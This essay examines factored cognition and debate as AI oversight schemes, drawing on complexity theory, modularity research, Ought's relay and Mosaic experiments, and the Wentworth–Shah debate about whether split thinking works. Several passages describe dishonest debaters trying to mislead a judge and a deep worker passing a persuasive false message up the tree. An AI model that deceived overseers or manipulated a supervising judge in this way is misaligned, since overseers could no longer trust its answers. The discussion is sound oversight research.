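In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) use complexity theory to describe which problems an unlimited number of workers can solve when each can do only a limited amount of work. They assume a judge who can do a polynomial amount of work, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Suppose the judge can pass subquestions to others with the same limit, who can do the same in turn, through a polynomial number of levels. Together they can then solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory. A debate between two AI systems in front of such a judge can solve the same problems if both systems argue perfectly.

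One of their examples is counting prime numbers. A judge can test whether one number is prime, but can't test every number below 2^60. In a tree of workers, one assistant can count the primes in the lower half of the range and another those in the upper half, and the judge can add the results. If the assistants divide their ranges in the same way, each range contains a single number after 60 levels. No worker does more than one addition or one test.

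Any computation with limited memory can be split by repeatedly halving the number of steps. To find what a computer's memory will contain after a million steps, one assistant finds its contents after half a million, and another continues from there. Twenty levels of halving reduce the task to single steps. A memory of *m* bits has only 2^*m* possible states, so a computation still running after 2^*m* steps must have repeated a state and will never stop. A tree with *m* levels is therefore always deep enough.

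Although the tree is shallow, counting the primes below 2^60 this way takes about 10^18 tests. At one second each, that is 37 billion years of work in total, however many workers share it. Irving and colleagues mention a direct method whose number of steps grows roughly with the square root of the range, which here means something like a billion steps. The tree takes far more work because halving the range makes no use of what mathematicians know about primes.

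The theorem therefore shows what is possible, but not how much work it would take. Neither the theorem nor Ought's point that the tree can carry out any algorithm shows that the workers could find the right procedure themselves. Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

Debate shifts work from the judge to the debaters. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) write in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original scheme assumed the honest side could simulate exponentially many steps, and they designed versions in which a polynomial number is enough. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measured only the judge's work and found that reading about 20 bits is enough for an input of a million bits. The transcript may be much longer, and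 the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

### How short a message can be

Even workers with unlimited time may need to send long messages. Communication complexity, a field Andrew Yao founded in 1979, is the study of how many bits two people must exchange to answer a question about all of the information when each holds only part of it.

Suppose Alice and Bob each know only their own calendar and want to find out whether they share a free hour next month, which has 240 working hours. Alice could send her whole calendar as 240 bits, one for each hour, and no exchange of questions is guaranteed to need fewer.

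The proof uses the cases in which Bob is free exactly when Alice is busy. There are 2^240 of them, one for each calendar Alice could have, and in all of them the two share no free hour. Suppose two of these cases led to the same exchange of messages. If Alice had her calendar from one case and Bob had his from the other, they would send those same messages again, since each sees only their own calendar and what the other has sent. They would again conclude that they share no free hour, but in at least one of the two ways of mixing the cases, they do share one. Every case therefore needs its own exchange, and 2^240 different exchanges require at least 240 bits. Accepting a small chance of error doesn't help much, because the number of bits still grows in proportion to the number of hours.

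Other questions about the same calendars need much shorter messages. If Alice and Bob want to know how many free hours they have in total, Alice can send her number in 8 bits. Checking whether two lists are identical also takes only a short message if they accept a small risk of error. For lists of a million yes-or-no entries, a randomly chosen fingerprint of about 80 bits would miss a difference less than once in a million times.

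The shared-hour problem can also be split by week. Each hour is independent of the others, so an assistant who sees both calendars for one week can report in a single bit whether that week contains a shared free hour. The messages are long only when the split gives each person one whole calendar, because the information about each of the 240 hours is then divided between two people. But Alice and Bob each know their own calendar, so both must hand their calendars over before the problem can be split by week.

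Message length can also determine how many levels a tree needs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues build on a game devised by Mauricio Karchmer and Avi Wigderson. Alice has a list of bits for which the answer to some question is no, Bob has a list for which it is yes, and they must find a position where the lists differ. The number of bits they must exchange equals the number of levels in the shallowest circuit that answers the question by combining two bits at a time. For example, if the question is whether a list of eight bits contains a 1, Alice's list is all 0s, and Bob can name the position of a 1 in three bits. A circuit that combines the eight bits in pairs also needs three levels. If Alice and Bob need a long exchange, a tree of workers who each combine two yes-or-no answers must have many levels, however many workers it has.

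Ought's pointers don't remove these limits. A worker can pass a whole calendar to an assistant as a pointer, which makes the question short, but the assistant still has to open the pointer and read the hours.

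## What does a wrong split cost, and can the right one be known in advance?

The transit planners could calculate how much a split would worsen the result because they knew which choices the districts shared. Usually people have to guess which choices affect one another. If they guess wrong, every worker can do well on their own part while the overall result stays poor.

Suppose one team in a company writes data files and another team reads them. Each team can use an old format or a new one. The table shows what the company earns.

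| | Readers use the old format | Readers use the new format |
|---|---|---|
| **Writers use the old format** | 5 | 2 |
| **Writers use the new format** | 2 | 10 |

Both teams start with the old format. If one team switches alone, the company's earnings fall from 5 to 2, so neither team switches. The company would earn 10 if both switched, but the teams never get there by improving separately. Someone who controlled both choices would find the best result by trying all four combinations.

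Suppose the writers already use the new format and the readers use the old one. If the readers act first, they switch and the company earns 10. If the writers act first, they switch back and the company is stuck at 5. If both teams act at once, each adopts the format the other is giving up, so they still don't match. They can go on swapping formats forever while the company earns 2.

### Landscapes with many peaks

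The biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model extends this example to any number of choices. *N* is the number of elements in a system, and *K* is the number of other elements that affect how much each one contributes to the whole. Kauffman used the model for genes, but *The Structure of Problem-Solving Knowledge and the Structure of Organisations* (Marengo, Dosi and colleagues, 2000) applies the same idea to aircraft design. A more powerful engine may make the aircraft worse unless the designers also adjust the wings.

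If each element has two settings, there are 2^*N* configurations, each with a score. A configuration is a peak if changing any single element would lower its score. The two teams have *N* = 2 and *K* = 1, and their peaks have scores of 5 and 10. When *K* is 0, each element has a best setting however the others are set, so there is only one peak and anyone can reach it by changing one element at a time.

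When *K* is *N* − 1, every element affects the contribution of every other. The model draws these contributions at random, so changing one element gives the whole system an unrelated score. A configuration is a peak if it scores higher than all *N* configurations that differ from it in one element, which has a probability of 1/(*N* + 1). With 12 elements, on average 1 in 13 of the 4,096 configurations is a peak, or about 315. Someone who improves one element at a time stops at the first peak they reach, which is probably not the highest.

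A small *K* doesn't guarantee that a problem can be split. Marengo and colleagues wrote a program to find the finest split that still allows separate searches to always reach the best configuration. Even when *K* was 1 or 2, the largest part in that split contained all or nearly all the elements. As in the square grid with a treewidth of 100, each element affects few others directly, but the connections run through the whole system.

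People who will accept a good answer instead of the best one can split a problem into smaller parts. In a game that Marengo and colleagues describe, two of three yes-or-no choices have to match. If the third choice is no, two noes pay 1 and two yeses pay 3. If the third choice is yes, they pay 2 and 4. Mismatches lose money. Someone who improves one choice at a time ends up with 4 or 2, depending on where they start. Giving one person both of the choices that have to match guarantees 4, but three people making one choice each are enough if a payoff of 2 is acceptable.

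### Too many parts or too few

Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004) used simulations in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* to measure how much a wrong split lowers performance. Each simulated firm had 30 yes-or-no choices in five groups of six. Choices within a group strongly affected one another, and a few links connected neighbouring groups. A firm's score was the average contribution of its choices, and a random design scored about 0.5.

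The firms did not know the true groups. They divided the choices into between 1 and 30 parts of equal size. In each round, every part tried changing one of its choices and kept the change if the part's own score rose. All the parts did this at the same time. Ethiraj and Levinthal ran each version 100 times.

After 100 rounds, firms with the correct five parts scored 0.680 on average. Undivided firms scored 0.663, and firms with 30 parts fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575. Small mistakes in the number of parts mattered little. Firms with three or six parts did about as well as those with five, but firms with ten or more did significantly worse.

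Having too few parts mainly slows improvement. An undivided firm tried one change per round, while a firm with five parts tried five. By round 1,000, the undivided firms had reached 0.685, slightly above the level where the five-part firms had stopped improving. The firms with 30 parts made little progress after round 10. Each part considered only its own choice and ignored how changing it affected the other choices in the true group. The other parts then reacted to the change, which often undid the benefit, as when both teams switch formats at once.

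Ethiraj and Levinthal also let ten firms copy higher-scoring parts from one another. When the firms used both copying and their own search, the five-part firms reached 0.718, and having too many parts was again worse than having too few. Each missing part lowered the score by about 0.006 and each extra part by about 0.0075. A firm could have at most four parts too few but up to 25 too many, so the largest possible loss was much greater from over-splitting than from under-splitting.

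When the firms could only copy, the result reversed and large parts did worse than small ones, because copying a large part can replace good choices along with bad ones. This version resembles asking several assistants the same subquestions and keeping the best answer to each, without anyone revising the answers afterwards. Small subquestions may work better in that setup than if each assistant kept adjusting their own answer.

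The simulated parts judged changes by their own scores, but even workers who can see the overall score may get stuck. Marengo and colleagues simulated 180 searchers on problems with 12 yes-or-no choices. Each searcher divided the choices into blocks of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12, with 30 searchers for each size. At each step, a searcher randomly changed one or more choices in a single block and kept the change only if the overall score rose, so it could never return to a combination it had left.

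For one problem, blocks of four were the finest split that could always reach the best answer, and every searcher using them did. Searchers with smaller blocks improved quickly at first but soon stopped at worse answers. Those with blocks of six were slower, and some got stuck, because the boundary between the two blocks split the middle group of four. Undivided searchers improved slowly but steadily. They had 4,096 combinations to search, whereas three blocks of four have only 3 × 16 = 48 settings.

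Marengo and colleagues then made the searchers compete. Every ten steps, copies of more successful searchers replaced the 30 with the lowest scores. The searchers with the correct split usually took over. But when the problem couldn't be split at all, searchers with smaller blocks displaced the undivided ones, even though only the undivided ones were certain to find the best answer eventually. A short trial of factored cognition could mislead in the same way, because a split that is too fine may look best until its answers stop improving.

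Marengo and Dosi (2005) argue in *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving* that if the parts of a problem depend strongly on one another, a decentralised organisation is unlikely ever to produce the best solution, and competition can't select a solution that nobody has produced. But nearly decomposable organisations generally reach good solutions faster. The best structure therefore depends on both the problem and the deadline, and a company may need separate teams for one project and a single group for another.

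When Intel developed the Itanium chip, its parts interacted more than their designers expected. As many as 500 people worked on it, in separate groups that didn't know exactly how their pieces would fit together. When a manager first combined the modules in mid-1996, the chip was too large to manufacture economically. The groups tried to shrink their modules, but the modules kept growing as the engineers refined them, and Intel eventually had to adopt a new manufacturing process. The engineers then tried to speed up the slowest signals, but a change to one module could affect the work of several hundred other people. The space on the chip and the time signals had to cross it were budgets that the modules shared, like the grant in the clinical trial.

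### Knowing the interactions first

Ethiraj and Levinthal knew the correct split because they had built the groups into their simulation. Someone with a new question needs to know where its parts interact to split it well, and often they can find this out only by answering the question. This is a serious objection to factored cognition, because the people who most need help with a question are the least able to split it.

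Marengo and colleagues' program for finding the finest workable split has this difficulty. It starts with a list of all the configurations ranked from best to worst, then checks whether separate searches can reach the best one. Anyone who had the list would already know the best configuration. They also note that finding the finest split takes more computation than solving the problem itself.

They also proved that every problem has a description that splits completely, but constructing it also requires ranking every configuration first. The configurations are numbered in binary from worst to best, and each digit becomes a separate choice. Changing any 0 to a 1 then gives a better configuration.

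Finding a good description sometimes takes much less knowledge. The company with two file formats could replace "Which format should the writers use?" and "Which format should the readers use?" with "Should the formats match?" and "Which format should the writers use?" Matching is better whichever format the writers use. Once the formats match, the company would answer the second question by choosing the new format, because changing that answer now switches both teams together. Someone who knows that the readers have to understand the writers' files could choose these questions without knowing any of the payoffs.

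In *Notes on the Synthesis of Form* (1964), the architect Christopher Alexander tried to derive splits from the interactions between a design's requirements. Designers usually organise their work under familiar concepts, and Alexander wanted to replace these with nearly independent groups of requirements. His main example was a plan for an Indian village of 600 people, with 141 requirements, such as collecting all the manure and protecting crops from insects, and about 1,400 interactions between them. He used a computer program to look for groups with few interactions between them. He then drew a diagram for each small group and combined the diagrams step by step into a plan for the village.

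The program could find the groups only after someone had listed the interactions. With 141 requirements, there are 9,870 pairs to consider, and about one in seven interacted. Steadman, who has written on theories of design, calls the procedure paradoxical because a designer must already imagine part of the solution to judge whether a form fits its surroundings. For example, collecting manure may compete with growing crops if the cattle sheds stand on fertile land, but not if they stand elsewhere, so the designer needs some idea of where the sheds will go to decide whether the two requirements interact.

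Even with a complete list, different methods can produce different groups. A programmer who later reimplemented most of Alexander's programs found that none exactly reproduced the division in the book. Alexander moved on to a more intuitive, almost spiritual way of designing, a change Gabriel (2023) traces in *Notes on "Notes on the Synthesis of Form"*.

### Parts that overlap

In his 1965 essay *A City is Not a Tree*, Alexander objected to dividing cities into separate units at all. He called a collection of units a tree if, for any two of them, either they share nothing or one contains the other. In a semilattice, units may overlap, as long as their common part is also a unit.

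His example is a drugstore in Berkeley with a newsrack in its entrance and a traffic light outside. People waiting for the light read the headlines, and some buy a paper. The newsrack belongs to the drugstore, but it also forms a unit with the traffic light and the pavement. A planner who puts every object in exactly one branch of a tree has to ignore one of these connections.

Alexander found the same pattern in Middlesbrough, an English city that a redevelopment plan divided into 29 neighbourhoods. The areas served by schools, youth clubs and post offices overlapped without matching one another or the neighbourhoods. He also calculated that a tree on 20 elements can contain at most 19 units with more than one element, counting the whole set, while a semilattice on the same elements can contain more than a million. These numbers measure how many possible units a tree leaves out, but not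 how many possible units matter in a real city.

Harary and Rockey (1976), in *A city is not a semilattice either*, agreed that this kind of analysis is valuable, but disputed some of Alexander's arguments and his conclusion that planners should model cities on semilattices. Problems with overlapping parts can sometimes still be split, as the treewidth method does using overlapping bags of variables. A tree fails when each worker ignores the overlaps. In Ought's scheme, for example, an assistant asked only how to shorten the wait at the traffic light wouldn't notice that a shorter wait would reduce newspaper sales.

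### Revising the split during the work

*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) describes how people make progress without knowing the right split in advance. A problem is ill structured if, for example, it has no definite test for a solution or no fixed list of possible solutions. Designing a house is ill structured in both ways, unless the architect reuses an old plan. The client may specify little more than a budget and the number of rooms, and the architect can't list every material and type of roof that might be worth considering.

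The architect divides the house into a floor plan and a structure, then divides the structure into supports, roofing and so on, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and electrical systems. Working on each part reminds the architect of requirements that nobody had stated at the start. For the heating, one such requirement is keeping the house at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is −5 outside. Simon concludes that the problem becomes well structured "in the small" while remaining ill structured in the large.

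Simon acknowledged that an architect who works this way may neglect interactions between the parts, undo an earlier solution, or forget why it was chosen. The finished house may then violate a requirement that an earlier version met. Training reduces this risk by teaching architects to divide the work in ways that deal with the main interactions. They also make some general decisions early, such as the style of the house, and apply them to every part.

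Large organisations need a further stage to repair the split. Simon quotes an account from the 1920s of how the British navy designed battleships. Senior officers first set general requirements such as speed and armour. Specialists then worked on the engines, guns, torpedoes and other systems, and some fourteen departments helped settle the final details. The hardest stage came when the drawings were nearly complete and it became clear that the requirements overlapped and the ship couldn't have the best of everything. The departments resolved these conflicts at round-table conferences.

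People therefore don't need the correct split at the start if they can notice conflicts and are able to redo some of the work. The order of the work can also reduce the effort needed. Marengo and colleagues proved that as a search gets closer to a peak, smaller parts eventually become enough to reach it. In the company with two formats, the teams have to choose the new format together, but afterwards each can improve its own software separately. A person in Ought's tree could similarly settle the strongly connected choices before sending out subquestions, if they can recognise those choices and have time to consider them.

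A split can also help people find a solution that isn't itself divided that way. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant listed properties that such a method should have, then invented systems with one property each, systems that combined several, and finally a method with all of them. The early systems helped by showing how each property could be achieved, but the finished method has no parts that correspond to the individual properties.

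This is good evidence that researchers can divide a search even when the solution can't be divided, but weaker evidence that isolated workers can. Whoever combined the properties needed to understand how the earlier systems worked, and knowing only that a system with one property existed would not have been enough. An assistant answering a subquestion would have to convey that understanding in its answer, which could greatly increase the amount of information passed between workers.

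### How people choose subgoals

A good subgoal can greatly reduce the work of planning. Suppose every junction in a maze offers three new paths and the exit is ten steps away. Someone who tries every path of that length has to check 3^10 = 59,049 of them. If they instead search for paths to a place halfway along the route, and then for paths from there to the exit, they have to check only 2 × 3^5 = 486, but they need to know beforehand that the place is on the way.

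In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) tested how people choose such places. They proposed that people pick subgoals that keep both the route and the planning short. For each set of subgoals, their model adds the number of steps to the planning time and averages the total over all the trips someone might have to make. The lower the average, the better the set. The best subgoals depend on how a person plans. In one example, a halfway point helped two systematic search methods but slowed a random walk, which often reached the goal without passing through that point.

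Correa and colleagues analysed results from 806 people, after excluding 146 whose routes were too inefficient. Each person learned one of 30 networks with eight locations. They made 30 longer trips and some short ones. During a trip they saw only the connections from their current location, but between trips they could look at the whole map. Participants were then asked which location they would visit on the way from one place to another, and which they would set as a subgoal.

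The best predictor of the answers was betweenness centrality, a measure of how often a location lies on the shortest routes between other places. On a street with five places in a row, the middle place lies partway along four of the ten possible trips, its two neighbours along three each, and the end places along none. The next best predictor was the model based on planning effort, in the version that assumed a step-by-step search to increasing depths. Its predictions are similar to those of betweenness, so people may use betweenness as a shortcut for reducing planning effort. How often participants had visited each location predicted their answers less well.

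People who named subgoals more often had taken shorter routes, but the correlation was modest (−0.29) and doesn't show that the subgoals made the routes shorter. The experiment also encouraged people to set subgoals and relied on their own reports of which ones they used.

These results partly answer the circularity objection. Correa and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best subgoals by trying every possibility takes more computation than solving a single task. But people can reuse the same subgoals for many tasks and estimate good ones from a sample of routes, so they don't need a full search for every task. An architect benefits from this when dividing a new house the way earlier houses were divided. The participants likewise practised in a network of eight places before naming any subgoals. Someone with an open research question may have no similar problems to learn from and no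 other use for the split.

Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulations suggest that when the interactions are unknown, it is better to err towards starting with parts that are too large, because the main harm is lost time. Ought's scheme limits this option. If one person can't deal with a group of strongly connected choices in 15 minutes, the group has to be split among several people, however badly that fits the problem. Workers with more time could keep such a group together.

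## What happened when people tried to split thinking?

In autumn 2018, Ought tried a time limit even shorter than 15 minutes. Programmers took ten-minute turns on a problem, and each left notes and code for the next, who knew nothing else about the earlier work. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both a mathematical idea and a program. One of the simpler ones asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Ought thought one programmer working alone would take 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem, and expected the relay to be much slower.

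### The relay

The first player received the problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes, the next player took over the document and the code. The relay ended when someone computed the right answer, which the website could confirm automatically. The 103 volunteer programmers began 40 problems, worked for 48 hours and solved four.

The players spread their work thinly, which may partly explain why they solved so few problems. Forty-eight hours divided among 40 problems is 72 minutes each, about as long as one person might have needed. On 15 of the problems, no more than five people took a turn, so people may have simply stopped working on some of the 36 that went unsolved. Others were nearly solved. After 13 attempts at A Scoop of Blancmange, the answer was off by only 0.00000001, but the problem still counted as unsolved.

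The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on one problem. They had to count the numbers in which neighbouring digits always differ by one and every digit from 0 to 9 appears. Their program recorded which digits each number contained, but one line marked the first digit as missing. Nobody corrected the line, and it probably contributed to the chain's failure. The website checked only the final answer, so it didn't show where the mistake was. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and the code, which was difficult in ten minutes. A small test might have exposed the mistake, because the only ten-digit number of this kind is 9876543210, and a program that marks the 9 as missing would count none.

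Catching up also took a lot of time. One player sometimes opened a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step, and in a few cases needed the whole ten-minute turn to read it. Suppose a problem takes one person an hour, and each new player needs eight minutes to catch up. That leaves two minutes of progress per turn, so the group needs 30 turns, or five hours. With 30-minute turns, three players could finish in under an hour and a half.

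The same player made the most progress when the notes listed a next step that didn't require understanding the whole problem. For a problem about primes, one such step was to write a fast test of whether a number is prime, a self-contained subtask that fitted into ten minutes. On another problem, Prize Strings, three players built on one another's work and reached the right answer. Players also learned to label their notes, cross out abandoned ideas and spend part of a turn preparing the next one.

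Ought drew few conclusions from the experiment. According to Ought (2018), players needed several attempts to learn that small contributions and clear notes helped the group more than rushing towards the answer. Some players could not have solved the problems alone either, and players could not be sure that code left by strangers was correct. Ought also did not rigorously compare the groups with people working alone. Ben Goldhaber, who led the experiment, later said that the failures might have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

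### Question trees in Mosaic

Relay players could all see the original problem, and nothing forced them to divide it. In the same months, Ought was testing Mosaic, a web app that confined participants to isolated workspaces arranged in a tree. Ought held seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college admission test. They generally had 90 seconds per workspace.

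Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few of those they attempted. Ought believed they could have solved many or all of them with more time. It also found that the 90-second limit made people frantic, which might make the problems harder than necessary. It became more optimistic about limiting each workspace's input and output, for example to 400 characters, instead of limiting thinking time.

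Ought also added "oracles", people with full background information and no time limit, who answered subquestions that others could clearly have split. This left more time for the doubtful parts, but a tree completed with oracles is weaker evidence, because one has to assume that ordinary workers could have handled the oracles' subquestions. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It expected that participants could learn to solve the SAT questions reliably, but thought the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

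By March 2019, Ought had switched from splitting the search for answers to splitting their evaluation. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change, including that any interesting task needed an extremely large tree. In the new trials, a judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a music review, such as what the reviewer thought of the album. The judge could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had access to the whole review, but one was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and for each one a new judge had to choose between the experts' answers in the same way.

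These trees grew too large as well. In an extreme case, 22 people worked for over two months on a tree with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments without answering the original question. Ought then changed the rules so that the two experts explored only one path through the tree and conceded the rest to each other.

Ought had expected participants to discover good strategies by playing, as people do in other games. They found some useful tactics, but many worked only under these rules and for music reviews. One strategy was to ask the experts for a procedure for choosing between the answers, then follow it. Ought thought several strategies were promising but none sufficient. It concluded that a few people, ideally with a background in probability and logic, needed to focus on developing strategies. By October 2019, it had not shown that the method worked reliably even for music reviews.

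### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, who had argued that good interfaces are scarce, wrote in 2022 that anyone with experience of companies could have predicted such failures. He called his post an uncharitable rant and said his considered opinions were usually kinder. He described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy. Its supporters reply that its workers would all be trying to help, but Wentworth thought most real bureaucrats are also decent people trying to help, and that their organisations still perform badly because coordination is difficult.

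Wentworth's main example is a contract. A business owner knows roughly what they want but little about law, and a lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. Wentworth expected an owner who was also an expert in contracts to write a much better one than the pair could. He had seen product designers who could program well do far better than designers who worked with engineers. Businesses would gain a great deal from a general solution to this problem, but they haven't found one in centuries.

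The contract example is an expectation based on experience, not a measured result. It also sets a high standard by comparing an owner who hires a lawyer with an owner who has legal training. The first owner may get a worse contract than the second would write, but probably a better one than they could write without the lawyer. Christiano's training method only requires the team to do better than a single member would alone.

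Wentworth accepted that some work splits well, such as production lines and competitive markets, and he was more optimistic about mathematics than about anything involving the real world. But a general method for aligning AI would have to split every subproblem that comes up, and a single one that people can't split could ruin the whole effort. This claim is about the structure of problems, but how much it matters also depends on the workers. An unsplittable subproblem is harmless if one worker can solve it whole, so one that takes forty minutes is an obstacle if each worker has ten minutes but not if each has a day.

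He also cited a participant's account of the relay. In that account, people kept repeating one another's work, the notes were mostly useless, and eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore them and solve the whole problem in five minutes. Wentworth thought this basically matched Ought's write-up, but the two differ. He guessed that turns lasted five minutes, but they lasted ten. The write-up mentions no lone solver, and it describes several problems on which players built on earlier work, including Prize Strings. He also remembered hearing about an upcoming experiment in summer 2019, months after the relay had ended. Most importantly, he treated the result as a clear failure of splitting, whereas Ought said the cause was unclear.

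Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was more hopeful about splitting, also expected the relay to go badly. Before anyone played, he predicted that a hard problem would take more than 50 times as long as it would take him alone, or over 1,500 turns. For a 45-minute problem, he thought the fifth player might well ignore the earlier notes and work out the answer. So the poor result isn't evidence for Wentworth's view over Shah's.

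Another reader pointed out that companies achieve things that individuals can't, and that successful start-ups tend to have many employees. Wentworth answered that success often leads to hiring, so the number of employees doesn't explain the success. A group of 100 can also match any one of its members by letting that person do the whole job, but factored cognition needs the group to succeed when every member does only a small part.

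### Would better workers solve it?

Some replies to Wentworth concern the workers more than the problems. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI alignment for many years, argued that real organisations fail largely because their members want different things. Economic theories of why firms exist and why markets are inefficient all assume conflicting interests. If everyone shared the same goals, most of the inefficiencies in these theories would disappear, and it would be hard to explain why large hierarchical firms exist. HCH would also have unlimited free labour for coordination. Dai was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, but thought that Wentworth had not explained why its workers would fail in the same way as employees.

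Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal but still had plenty of coordination problems. He thought people also need prices and credit for good work as sources of information. Another participant described a shared house during the COVID-19 pandemic, where the housemates trusted one another yet spent hours each week negotiating what each could do. They agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on. This greatly reduced the negotiating, because they could use one number instead of explaining at length what each outing was worth and what it risked.

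Dai accepted that sharing such information takes work, but doubted that this would matter much with unlimited free labour. The housemates' experience supports Wentworth's point that people with compatible aims can still find it hard to learn what others know. How much they need to learn depends on the problem. Free labour can supply more people to explain what they know, but the person who has to combine their answers still has only 15 minutes.

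Shah also expected conflicts of interest to matter less, since the workers could be copies of one AI system trained simply to do the task. He added that copies could share a protocol, a set of agreed rules for dividing questions and reporting answers. Training every employee in a complicated protocol costs more as a company grows, but an AI developer could train one model and copy it. Wentworth accepted this advantage, but thought that if a shared protocol was supposed to make HCH work, it should be more central to the proposals, and that people should test it on humans soon.

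The Mosaic trials give some support to both. Participants in the first trials had not agreed on basic norms, such as whether to use all the time available for a question or return what they didn't need. Copies would have to settle such things only once. But the later players' strategies often depended on the rules of the game and on music reviews. If strategies are generally this specialised, developers may have to work out a new protocol for each new kind of problem.

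Using identical workers also makes voting less effective at correcting mistakes. Ought found that even skilled participants made mistakes, and planned to give the same subtask to several people and let them vote. If three people each have a 10 percent chance of error and err independently, the majority will be wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. If the three are copies that always make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong 10 percent of the time.

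Wentworth's other worry applies even to well-meaning workers. Instead of answering their question, someone deep in the tree might argue persuasively that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. Each person convinced by the argument passes it up, whether or not it is true. If one worker in a million produced such a message, the million assistants on the third level of Ought's tree would produce one on average. The more workers there are, the more persuasive the best of these messages is likely to be. Shah agreed that this kind of selection could be a major problem, but didn't think real organisations provided good evidence that it makes teams worthless.

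### How much do workers have to explain?

An engineer who commented on Wentworth's post raised the objection that depends most on the structure of problems. He agreed that ten people can design a better and more complex product than any one of them could. In his experience, though, they have to keep explaining things to one another until their understanding of the task largely overlaps, partly because abstractions don't hide every detail that matters. The best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes a different algorithm, so he often worked on both. He thought the project would collapse if the ten people were replaced with 100 who each spent a tenth of the time.

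Brooks (1974), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, had worked out some of the arithmetic after managing the programmers of IBM's System/360. He argued that people and months are interchangeable only when workers don't need to communicate, as in picking cotton. Other tasks can't be divided at all, and bearing a child takes nine months however many women are assigned to it. In between are tasks whose parts all need coordinating with one another. A group of *n* workers then has

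*n*(*n* − 1)/2

pairs who have to talk. Ten workers form 45 pairs, and 100 workers form 4,950.

Suppose the engineer's ten colleagues each work 100 hours on a project. If each pair talks for six minutes, each person talks for 54 minutes and has about 99 hours left to work. If 100 people work ten hours each, the total is the same, but talking for six minutes with each of the 99 others takes 9.9 hours, which leaves each person six minutes to work.

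New workers also need training, and they can't divide that work among themselves. In one of Brooks's examples, three programmers fall a month behind, and their manager adds two more. One of the three spends a month training them, and the team has to divide the work again. The project finishes as late as it would have without them. Brooks's law, which he called an outrageous oversimplification, is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The relay brought in a new person every ten minutes, and each one needed training.

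Brooks also cited figures from Joel Aron of IBM on nine large programming projects. Each programmer wrote about 10,000 instructions a year on systems with very few interactions among programmers and among parts of the system, 5,000 on those with some, and 1,500 on those with many. These were different systems, and the ones with many interactions may also have been harder to write. Brooks raised a similar doubt about figures from Bell Labs, because he couldn't tell whether the harder programs needed more people or having more people slowed the work.

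Ought's tree avoids the growth in the number of pairs. A tree of 101 people has 100 links, compared with 5,050 if everyone talked to everyone. Having fewer links helps when the parts interact weakly, but when they interact strongly, the tree cuts off the conversations that the engineer's team depended on. A related comment on factored cognition compares it to a meeting where each person presents a report and then leaves. In such a meeting, someone who tried an idea last week and saw it fail can't warn the others when they suggest it later.

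Shah's last argument was about scale. If each worker can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of iterated amplification approximate an organisation of 2^100 workers (about 10^30), which could use strategies that no human organisation can. Wentworth replied that organisations seem to get worse as they grow, and that someone could defend almost any plan by hoping for a sudden change at enormous size. Shah agreed that scale helps only if a larger group of 15-minute workers does at least slightly better than a smaller one. He believed it would, partly because small teams often do better than individuals.

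Shah and Wentworth disagreed less when they imagined organisations made of their own copies. Shah thought a group of Shahs would do much better than one if they had time to learn and adapt a protocol. Wentworth also thought a small team of Wentworths would do far better than he could alone. But he expected his copies to refuse to work in a bureaucracy and instead form small teams that worked in person, keep in touch through online forums, and offer rewards for solving problems.

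These copies would be able to talk freely, unlike Ought's workers. If the relay had used copies of one good programmer, differences in skill would not have been a problem, but a copy who opened a ten-page document would still have had only ten minutes to read it and make progress.

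## When do teams of AI agents do better than one?

Ought's volunteers differed in skill and effort, which makes it hard to compare a group with one person. AI agents, which are language models that work in steps and can use tools such as a search engine, allow a fairer comparison because researchers can give a team and a single agent the same model, tools and amount of computation. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this for 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Averaged over models, team results ranged from 70 percent worse than a single agent's to 80.8 percent better.

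### Six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues built four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an agent called the orchestrator hands out subtasks and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct conversation between the other agents. The table shows how often a single agent succeeded and the relative change in success for two kinds of team.

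| Task | Single agent's success rate | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Teams did best on questions about companies. One agent could read news and regulatory decisions, another could search company filings, and a third could assess the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these searches one after another and covered less.

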